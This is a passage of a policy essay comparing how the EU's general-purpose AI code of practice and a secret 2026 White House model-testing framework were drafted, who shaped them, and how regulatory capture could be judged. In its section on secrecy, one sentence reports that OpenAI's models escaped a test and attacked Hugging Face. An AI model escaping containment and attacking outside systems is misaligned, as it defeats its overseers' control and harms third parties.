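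Academics' dependence on computing power is harder to remedy than their dependence on grants. Few universities can afford to train a frontier model, so academics who want to study one need a company's permission or an open-weight model. This gives them a direct interest in the dispute over openness. Scientific American reported that the computer scientist Mark Riedl worried about how Biden's executive order would affect open science and "the democratization of AI". Jakob Foerster, an engineer at Oxford, wanted governments to pay for large-scale AI research in public institutions, so that those institutions would be more than "a referee or commentator".

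*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) acknowledges that working with companies has advantages, including access to data that academics could not otherwise get. The civil society participants at Bletchley proposed requiring companies to open their systems to independent evaluators on terms set by regulators and researchers, which would cost less than Foerster's proposal.

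## The European Union's code of practice, drafted with about a thousand participants

Between November 2024 and March 2025, the European Union published three drafts of a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. About a thousand people took part in the process. The White House had taken nearly the opposite approach to its terms for advanced AI, and campaigners apparently never saw a draft.

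The code spells out duties that the EU's AI Act states in general terms. The Act, which came into force in August 2024, obliges companies that offer general-purpose AI models to document them and respect copyright. Companies with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as serious harm to public health, security or fundamental rights. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that declines must show in some other way that it obeys the law. Companies therefore had more reason to contest the code's wording than that of the 2023 agreements.

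### How the drafting worked

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, ran the process. It had leaned towards drafting the code in private but changed course under public and political pressure, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. In July 2024 the Commission invited AI companies, other businesses, civil society, copyright owners' organisations and academics to register by 25 August.

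A consultation in the summer of 2024 drew almost 430 submissions, and nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Participants joined one or more of four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, another with identifying systemic risks, a third with reducing those risks by technical means, and the fourth with managing them inside a company.

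The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to chair the groups and draft the code. The chairs wrote a first draft, took comments in meetings and in writing, wrote a second, and repeated the process. They received 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). Nobody voted on the text, and the chairs could accept or reject any comment.

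In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs warned that unchanged passages were not necessarily final, because "we simply may not have addressed these aspects yet". A group whose request was missing from the new draft therefore could not tell whether the chairs had rejected it or had not yet addressed it. The participants' role went beyond consultation but fell short of full drafting, because only the chairs could change the text.

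According to CSIS, academics and individual experts made up more than two-thirds of those at the opening meeting, industry 21% and model providers 4%. That leaves roughly a tenth for everyone else, including civil society organisations. The providers' small share drew criticism, whereas in 2023 the complaint had been that civil society, smaller firms and academics were left out. IAPP's *Looming challenges for the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* argued that the providers deserved a more prominent role because they had to follow the code and knew the technology best.

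### The companies' separate workshops

Before each round of drafting, the AI Office invited the providers to workshops where they could talk directly with the chairs, an opportunity the other participants lacked. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice* (2024) announced that the discussions would follow Chatham House rules, under which participants may repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. The Commission promised to share high-level minutes with everyone else.

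In April 2025 two campaign groups that monitor corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published an investigation of the process. They interviewed insiders, some of them anonymously, and analysed lobbying papers, including confidential ones that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that:

- fifteen American companies, nearly half the total, were on the list of those invited to the provider workshops;
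- other participants had to submit questions beforehand through an online tool, where colleagues could vote for them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten;
- during the meetings these participants could not unmute themselves or use a chat, and could react to speakers only with emojis;
- according to its sources, the AI Office did not distribute the promised minutes of the provider workshops;
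- civil society got a workshop of its own only after the third draft.

Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, attended that last workshop and said officials told participants that only minor changes were still possible.

The two groups are opponents of the companies, and they do not say how many people they interviewed. They also slightly understate how much participants could speak in the ordinary meetings. They mention deadlines for requesting a speaking slot, so some participants did speak, and the Commission says participants could give verbal feedback. But their central finding, that the companies had meetings with the chairs that others could not attend, does not depend on anonymous sources, because the Commission had announced those meetings itself.

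This makes the Commission's public reply hard to accept. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* offers a better defence, that providers were the code's main addressees. Under the AI Act, the AI Office may invite providers to participate in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others may "support the process". Only providers can sign the code. These are good reasons to hold workshops with the companies, but they don't explain why civil society had to wait until the third draft for one.

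Alexander Peukert, a law professor who co-chaired the work on copyright, made his meetings public. Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* lists at least nine individual meetings with AI and software companies between January and May 2025, including two with OpenAI and others with Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. He had five with copyright owners, including the photo agency Getty Images and a music publishers' confederation.

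The campaigners also complained about consultants. The Commission had hired two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies, to support the drafting. Wavestone had won a "Microsoft Partner of the Year" award, and Intellera belongs to Accenture, which earns a lot from generative AI services. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the campaigners took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Insiders told the campaigners that the consultants organised meetings, collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments. Summarising gives some influence, since a busy chair may read the summary instead of the submission. But Christoph Demmke, a specialist in public management, told the campaigners that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict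 of interest.

Access may have become more unequal towards the end. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* on 30 June that a few leading American companies had exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Paul Nemitz had been a director at the Commission until that year, so he was well placed to know, but the article gives no source for the claim. The companies' access was not quite exclusive, since Peukert's list shows that he discussed the "final version" with the German, Italian and Finnish governments in the last week of June, two weeks before the Commission published it.

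### Writers and small firms

Copyright owners had not featured much in the disputes of 2023, but in Europe they were among the most persistent critics. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, wanted to find allies among the participants. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, she asked for a full list of names and did not get one, so she wrote down every name she saw on the screen and looked the people up afterwards. The thousand participants could each send in comments but could not easily work together, a problem that a smaller negotiation would not have had.

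The schedule also made participation difficult. The Commission had promised the third draft for the week of 17 February 2025, but it arrived on 11 March, without warning according to the campaigners' sources. Participants had until 30 March to comment. A large company could give such a draft to a team of lawyers, whereas many civil society groups had one or two people following the entire process. The Writers' Council complained to the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, about a "rushed procedure".

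The third draft gave writers weaker protection than the second. The second would have required companies to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they got from others, while the third asked them only to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". Google and Microsoft had objected that the stricter wording would reverse the burden of proof, so that they would have to show they had obeyed copyright law rather than others having to show they had not.

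Small firms had no workshop of their own during the first rounds either. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the chairs said they planned to invite "downstream industry", which builds products on other companies' models, to extra workshops. Hugging Face advocated for some smaller developers. Its comments on the first draft, in *EU AI Act* (2024), described a community that includes small businesses and open-source contributors. But Hugging Face is worth billions of dollars and was on the list for the provider workshops.

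The code's text served small firms better than the meetings did. The safety rules apply only to the few companies with the most advanced models, and the drafts exempted certain open-source models from the transparency duties. The Act already required that exemption, so it came from the legislators rather than the working groups.

### How discrimination left the mandatory list

The dispute over the list of systemic risks was the most revealing, because a company must test for every risk on it. The Commission published each draft, so readers can trace one item, discrimination, from the first draft to the last.

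| Version | Published | Comments due | Status of discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November | A systemic risk, if "large-scale" and "illegal" |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | The same, on the mandatory list |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March | Optional |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | – | Not among the four risks that companies must always assess |

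CDT (2024) asked the chairs to broaden the first version. It wanted them to delete "large-scale", because the word might lead companies to neglect discrimination against small minorities, and "illegal", because nobody yet knew how discrimination law would apply to this technology. The chairs kept both words. According to MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*, the second draft's mandatory list also included cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; large-scale manipulation; and loss of human oversight. The chairs added a weaker category of "additional risks for consideration".

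Google and Microsoft then argued that discrimination belonged in the weaker category. They used identical wording, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, which obtained their papers. The chairs moved discrimination to that category in the third draft. A company now had to consider discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

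The companies' position had a legal basis. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to high-impact capabilities. A crude program that sorts job applications can discriminate as badly as a frontier model, but only a very capable model can give much help with designing a virus. On this reading, discrimination is a serious harm but not a systemic risk, and other laws and other parts of the Act should deal with it.

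CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) called this too narrow, pointing out that the Act's introductory recitals name harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. Members of the European Parliament who wrote to Virkkunen agreed, and objected that the chairs were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" what the legislators had passed. They called it a "dangerous, undemocratic move", according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). I think CDT would have the stronger textual argument if recitals could replace a definition, but they only guide how it is read.

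The final code requires companies always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies must also identify other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes this as a duty to list risks from set types and work out how each might arise. A company therefore has to look for such risks, but it can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination. Google and Microsoft got most of what they wanted, but the critics kept the required search, which could still identify that risk.

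The sequence does not prove that the chairs moved discrimination because two companies asked, since the legal argument may have persuaded them. When the Commission announced the third draft, it credited feedback in general, without naming anyone. The chairs can't easily clear this up because they signed a declaration that bars them from disclosing details of the drafting before July 2030 without the AI Office's permission.

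Other critics thought the third draft went too far because it required companies with the riskiest models to obtain an outside assessment before release. In Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), the legal scholar Martin Ebers objected that the Act does not require this, and that a code meant to clarify a law must not add to it. Members of Parliament had similarly argued that the code must not take anything away from the law. Ebers exaggerated when he wrote that the drafting had no input from the Parliament or oversight from member states, since the chairs had presented their work to a parliamentary group and to national experts. But he was right that the process had few fixed rules, and the thirteen experts did not gain a legislature's authority by inviting a thousand people to comment.

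### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August that twenty-six companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Meta refused, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the rest as "overreach". TechInformed, a technology news site, noted that no Chinese company had signed.

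Meta was on the list for the provider workshops and had its own meeting with Peukert, so a lack of access does not explain its refusal. The final wording was not the whole reason either, since Nemitz and Oueslati write that Meta had announced its refusal in February, months before the text was finished.

Threats like this gave the companies leverage that no other participant had. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without the companies' signatures the code would be "a joke", so the drafters had to offer terms the companies would sign. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the process, but its absence did not threaten the code in the same way. Other groups stayed because they feared the text would be weaker without them, even though taking part might make it look more legitimate than they thought it was.

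A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* said that Commission officials had proposed a grace period for signatories in private meetings with the providers, and admitted it only after the press found out. Participants could comment on the full text of the code, but they had no say in how leniently the Commission would enforce it because the grace period was not in any draft.

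### The code in late 2026

By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, with xAI still signed up to one chapter. Some signatories had joined since the first announcement, and others, such as Accexible, were no longer listed. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, four of the five leading labs of 2023, remained signatories.

The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026. The unit that evaluates them had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Three weeks later the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November it was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and civil society groups were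 urging EU leaders to support full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

People are still arguing about what the code means. In February 2026 the European Ombudswoman opened an inquiry after a member of the European Parliament complained that the code excuses companies from some of the energy-use records the Act requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. In October the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gave guidance on just one commitment, about who inside a company is responsible for systemic risks.

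Whoever interprets the code can therefore still affect what companies have to do. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code consistently. Civil society has a place in a different body, the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which in November elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe as one of two co-chairs. Her position is more lasting than anything campaigners obtained in Washington or at Bletchley, but the Forum advises on the Act as a whole and does not decide how to interpret the code.

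### What wide participation bought and cost

The clearest gain was that outsiders could see what was changing while there was still time to object. CDT could compare the second and third drafts and protest within weeks, and members of Parliament could write to the commissioner before the text was final. Much of this benefit came from publishing the drafts and would have remained without the online meetings. Clauses that resulted from the comments of a union or a rights group are harder to identify, partly because the chairs did not have to say whose comments they had used.

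Drafting took just over nine months from the opening meeting, about four times as long as the White House's ten weeks, and the code missed its legal deadline of 2 May 2025 by more than two months. But the code is a much bigger text, with 18 commitments in the third draft, each with detailed measures. The delay also had causes other than the participants. Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of 'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice'* mentions intense lobbying by large technology companies and widespread criticism, and the US government had sent a letter opposing the code.

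Seven of the fifteen firms that signed the White House commitments in 2023 were listed as signatories of the European code in September 2026. Meta was the most important of the eight absentees, some of which, such as Palantir, may not offer models that the code covers. Wide participation is a poor explanation for the rest of the gap, since Meta objected to the code's content and legal effects, and companies are less willing to sign a promise that a regulator will use to judge them than one without penalties. The companies that did sign had read the same published drafts as their critics, which suggests that showing a text to outsiders does not by itself drive companies away.

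## The White House testing framework of 2026

The White House set itself a deadline of 1 August 2026 to finish a framework for testing frontier models. It met the deadline but did not publish the text, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft. The European Commission, by contrast, published its code.

### What the order asked for

President Trump ordered the framework on 2 June. His executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to do two things.

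They had to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that decision, and officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
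- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- help the government choose those partners, who would use the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, not from public release as news reports often said. The government therefore gets access first, the partners second and presumably everyone else third. A software company on the partner list could work with a new model before its competitors, so those competitors have good reason to want to know how officials choose the partners.

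The framework was also meant to set out how the government would protect a company's secrets while it had the model. The order does not classify any of this, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) pointed out that it does not require publication either.

The order directs the agencies to design the framework "with AI developers". It gives civil society no role and mentions researchers only as possible recipients of the assessments. In 2023, officials kept campaigners away from the draft without any written instruction to do so.

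### How voluntary it was

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive that took its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that opposes authoritarian government, says that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply and that the department relied on an export-control power never before used on an AI model. Mythos 5 returned first to a limited set of "trusted partners", whom the government did not name. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

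After that, a company would hesitate to decline to take part. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) treats the arrangement as a de facto licensing system.

This weakens the best defence of the 2023 talks, which was that the White House had no power over the companies and needed their consent. In June 2026 the White House had just shown that it could stop a release. It had some of the leverage that Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute had wanted governments to bring to such negotiations, so it could have let a few more people read the draft.

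### Who saw the draft

In late April, before there was an order, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House, held one meeting with technology and cybersecurity companies and another with their trade groups. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the meetings covered the security concerns raised by advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

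A nearly identical order was ready in late May, and the White House had invited leading AI executives to see Trump sign it, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reported that Trump postponed the ceremony because he worried the policy could weaken America's technological edge. By early July the government was negotiating with AI companies over voluntary standards for releasing advanced models, according to a Financial Times report cited in Stan's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026).

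In mid-July the cyber director's office sent a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The date comes from The Information, a technology news site, as summarized in Chinese by 杨 in *报道：特朗普政府即将敲定AI自愿监管框架*. The three companies returned joint edits, as Data Privacy and Security Insider also reported. Nobody outside the talks knows what the companies changed or whether officials accepted the changes.

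The joint reply is the most troubling detail in this history because the three labs, by submitting joint edits, gave officials one industry position instead of three. Senator Rounds had defended the closed Senate forums of 2023 by arguing that the guests were competitors with different views. Rivals who dislike each other's proposals will point out the self-serving ones, which gives the public some protection when nobody else is present.

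The framework may contain terms the labs disliked. In 2023 officials had asked the companies to suggest their own rules, whereas in 2026 the companies were responding to a government draft. According to the Chinese summary, Anthropic and OpenAI had also complained publicly about the government's interference with their releases.

On Monday 3 August an official announced that the framework was complete and that the administration was engaging with "many more" companies than those three. The official would not describe the framework's contents or say who had seen it. The official added that something being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*.

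The next day White House staff went through the text with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies", according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. But Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations. Both accounts can be right if officials invited a few smaller companies and left out the rest. It is unclear which smaller companies attended, and even these may have been worth billions of dollars.

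It is also unclear whether the smaller firms could change the text. Forlini described it as "the current draft", although an official had called it complete the day before. If it was final, the firms were only being briefed, but if it was still a draft, they had a better opportunity to influence it than any startup is known to have had before the White House announcement of July 2023.

### What leaked

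The press reported the first details within a day of the meeting. Three people familiar with the policy said it would not apply to open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Fortune added that companies were to submit models as close to launch as possible, and that officials from various parts of the administration, rather than a single agency, would run the review.

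The exemption spared many of the developers who had been left out a review that their larger competitors would face. It came less than two weeks after the open letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and others warning against premature restrictions on open models. Axios reported that people at the meeting discussed such models, that Nvidia's staff were present, and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump the week before. The timing doesn't show that any of this led to the exemption. If lobbying did help, small open-source developers owed the exemption partly to Nvidia, a very large chipmaker that shared their interest.

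The exemption also had drawbacks. Fortune noted that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily, or what would happen if they did. A hospital or bank might prefer a model that the government has examined. Protect Democracy added that independent open-source developers seemed to have no way of becoming trusted partners. A small developer may therefore avoid the duties but also lose the benefits, and it cannot weigh the two without the text. Fortune also pointed out that the exemption covered the Chinese models that worried Washington most.

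### The objections

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision not to publish "baffling". He wrote on X that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world". McGuire works on China and emerging technologies, so he is unlikely to overlook the security risks of telling Beijing too much.

The problems his two adjectives describe are worse in combination. A company that breaks a voluntary promise pays no fine, so it mainly has to fear embarrassment, and critics cannot embarrass it for breaking a rule they have never read. The White House can still punish the company in private, for instance by leaving it off the list of trusted partners, but then the public cannot tell whether officials are enforcing the rules or doing favours.

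In an interview excerpted in the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, the institute's Aya Ibrahim said that outsiders cannot judge whether the benchmarks are any good because neither the framework nor the government's evaluations are public. She also complained of having "no visibility" into who was shaping the framework.

*White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares the framework to bank regulation, where outside auditors need to understand how regulators define a violation. The comparison is a good one because regulators keep much of what they learn about individual banks confidential but publish the rules that all banks must follow.

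On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy & Technology led 28 organisations in a letter asking Trump to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right to Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. No trade union signed, although an association of voice actors did. The signatories warned that sharing the text with only the largest companies could distort the market and "enable regulatory capture". Stan (2026) made the same complaint in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noting that only big companies had read the rules.

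These groups asked for less than the critics of 2023 did. The open letter to Rishi Sunak demanded an equal seat at the table. The letter to Trump says the government should develop the framework openly, but its main request is that the groups be allowed to read the framework.

The signatories also argued that Congress needed the text while it was working on its own laws. Protect Democracy gave the more immediate example of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the same order had created for companies and agencies to share information about software flaws. The clearinghouse relies on legal protections that were due to expire on 30 September, so Congress had to decide whether to extend them without knowing which companies took part or on what terms.

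### What national security can justify

The White House declined to comment to Axios, and Forlini thought it unclear whether the motive for secrecy was national security or a wish to avoid outside advice. National security is a much better reason to keep some parts of the scheme secret than others.

The case for keeping the benchmarks and the threshold classified is strong. If the NSA published the tasks it uses to measure hacking ability, they would soon turn up in the data that companies train on, and a high score would prove little. If it published the threshold, a foreign intelligence service would learn how much capability the United States considers dangerous. The critics did not dispute this. Protect Democracy wrote that it was not seeking classified information, and the 28 organisations accepted that officials might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions.

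Secrecy is harder to justify for the unclassified terms. Protect Democracy asked for the text of the framework, the conditions of participation, the names of the participants and the criteria for granting access to models. A hacker would probably gain little from knowing how a company submits a model or who has to sign a nondisclosure agreement. But a list of trusted partners would show thieves where to look for an unreleased model, and a description of how officials guard it would help them more. Officials could black out those passages and publish the rest.

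Secrecy about the terms also weakens security. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident on 26 August, and two independent research groups published an analysis the same day. The government had disclosed less about its rules than OpenAI had about this failure. Protect Democracy argued that the people trying to prevent a repeat could not tell whether the government's review tests for this kind of failure, or whether the new safeguards conflict with federal requirements.

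Protect Democracy had requested the records on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. The first 132 pages arrived within two weeks, almost entirely blacked out. The group showed them to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who found little beyond the names of two officials involved, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The group's lawyer expected to agree a timetable for further releases soon.

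### The four stages in 2023 and 2026

| Stage | Commitments of July 2023 | Framework of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | Officials met four chief executives, then held listening sessions with unions and campaigners | Officials met technology companies and their trade groups |
| Drafting the text | Seven companies worked with officials for ten weeks | Three companies returned joint edits within about two weeks |
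| Being in the room | Seven companies attended the announcement | Large companies and some smaller ones attended a staff meeting |
| Signing or checking | The White House named the companies and published the text that day | The White House published neither the text nor a list of participants |

Civil society had a smaller role at the first stage in 2026 than in 2023. No published account of the 2026 process mentions anything like the 2023 listening sessions. Foreign governments may also have had a smaller role. The White House consulted twenty of them in 2023, whereas Axios reported that allies outside the 2026 process would be left guessing about the framework.

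The 2023 and 2026 processes differ most at the last stage. The 2023 text was public immediately, so critics such as Linda Griffin of Mozilla could argue about particular clauses. In 2026 critics had only a few leaks to work from, so they wrote mostly about secrecy rather than what the framework should say.

In June the White House also curbed the role of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI evaluates frontier models before release and is another public source of information about their capabilities.

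### From September to December

At the end of September, Trump held a roundtable with technology executives, after which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, accept third-party assessments, and have an independent board committee review reports on their internal controls. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it.

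As in July 2023, outsiders at least learned what these promises were about. But the roundtable was again between the president and the heads of large companies, and no smaller developer signed.

The White House had still not published the framework on 13 October, when Conner listed open questions about it, including which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. By early December there was no public sign that the White House had released the text, that anyone had leaked it in full, or that officials had begun to consult civil society about it. Public debate had moved on to bills in Congress and Dario Amodei's proposals for a law, which outsiders could read.

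## Who should draft the terms

The people in these disputes disagree about who should write the text and who should only comment on it. Hardly any of them want to shut the companies out, because the companies know the models best. Who should do the drafting was a practical question in Washington by December 2026, when members of Congress had published three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI and one of the leading labs had written a fourth.

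### Five candidates

In 2023, governments had officials draft the agreements with the leading labs, for reasons of knowledge, speed and consent. Companies offer to draft laws as well as voluntary promises. In October 2026 someone leaked a bill that Anthropic had sent to a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said that "federal policymakers wanted to know what this could look like in bill form" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). An office with few technical staff can get a usable text quickly this way. But whoever writes the first draft largely decides what others argue about, and readers of a bill find it easier to object to a bad clause than to notice a missing one. OpenAI's proposal in September for "industry-led standards", which the IAPP reported, could leave even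 officials out of much of the drafting.

In a multi-stakeholder process, companies, campaigners, academics and officials write a text together. People who live with a technology know things about it that its makers don't, and a group that has helped to write a rule has a reason to defend it later. The European code of practice is the largest attempt at this in AI, but an earlier American case shows how such talks can fail. In 2014 the NTIA, part of the US Commerce Department, brought companies and privacy groups together to write a code for facial recognition. Nine privacy advocates, including the Center for Democracy & Technology, walked out in June 2015 because the companies would not agree to ask people's consent before identifying them by name in the street. The remaining participants finished the text without them. The campaigners had less leverage than the companies, whose departure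 would have made a code for companies pointless.

Independent experts, such as the academics who chaired the European drafting, can write a coherent text without gaining from any particular clause. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes a larger role for researchers, organised around one of their main conferences. However, science can't settle how much risk the public should tolerate, and voters can't remove a professor who gets it wrong. Politicians also choose which experts to believe. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of the research used by American congressional committees and think tanks, which found that only 5% of the papers were cited by both sides of politics.

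Tran and colleagues borrow a distinction that partly answers this objection. An "issue advocate" uses evidence to narrow the choices to a favoured policy, while an "honest broker" uses it to widen them. Experts who drafted three versions of a clause and explained the effects of each would leave the political choice to politicians.

A legislature can bind companies that refuse to sign anything, and voters can replace its members. It also does much of its work in public. Anyone can still watch the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024, which *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses, whereas Schumer's forums left no public recording. Critics usually complain that legislatures are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree who takes a full day to say hello in *The Lord of the Rings*.

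Legislators can save time by setting broad aims and leaving the details to a regulator, but then lobbyists will concentrate on the regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that the lobbying would come from outside the AI industry as well as within it. Hospitals, lawyers, media companies and universities all have interests that AI threatens, and they might press a central regulator to protect those interests at the public's expense.

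Citizens chosen by lot have nothing to sell and no election to win, and they can spend months on one subject. In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia asked 160 of them to design a new voting system, then put their proposal to a referendum unchanged. It won 57.7% of the vote, just short of the 60% it needed. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about a thousand Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. About half of the public's principles overlapped with the company's own.

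The weakness of citizens' panels is that somebody else sets the question, chooses the speakers and decides what to do with the answer. The organisers of the People's Panel in London set the question and chose the speakers. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the climate proposals of 150 randomly chosen citizens "without filter", then immediately rejected three of the proposals, and parliament weakened others.

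A government could combine these methods. For instance, citizens could choose the problems, experts could write the clauses and legislators could vote on them. How closely each drafter needs watching depends partly on what counts as capture.

### Two tests for capture

In his classic paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler wrote that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The state can give an industry subsidies, fixed prices, help against substitutes for its products and protection from new competitors. Stigler's best-known example of protection from competitors was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not admitted a new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

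Stigler's explanation depends on who has a reason to pay attention. If a rule adds a dollar to every air ticket, a few airlines gain millions, so they hire lobbyists and support friendly politicians. The rule costs each passenger too little to justify spending an afternoon studying it, so the politicians hear mainly from airlines. Stigler tested this idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. He found looser limits where many farmers owned trucks, and stricter ones where trucks threatened the railways' short-distance business.

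Sam Altman's support for licences in 2023 fits Stigler's theory that industries capture their regulators. But Stigler largely inferred capture from who benefited, and an industry can benefit from a rule that is good for everybody. Airlines gain from safety inspections because people are more willing to fly. Congress also opened the airline market to competition in 1978, against the wishes of most carriers, which is hard to explain if the carriers had controlled the regulation.

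Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). By their definition, capture means that an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. In his chapter on evidence, Carpenter asks anyone who alleges this to do three things:

1. state what the public interest requires, in a form that others can dispute;
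2. show that the policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
3. show that the industry meant this to happen and did something that plausibly caused it.

Carpenter and Moss also separate strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the industry has made a rule worse but it still does some good. A rule is worth repairing if the capture is weak, but strong capture is a reason to abolish it or start again. Carpenter adds a "corrosive" kind, in which companies weaken regulation instead of using it against competitors.

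The White House commitments of July 2023 cannot be judged by this test, because no public draft shows whether the companies changed the text. The European code is easier to judge, since its drafts are public and campaigners obtained some of the companies' lobbying papers. In the dispute over discrimination, the first step is the difficult one, because the companies had a respectable legal argument for taking discrimination off the mandatory list.

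### A third party in the talks

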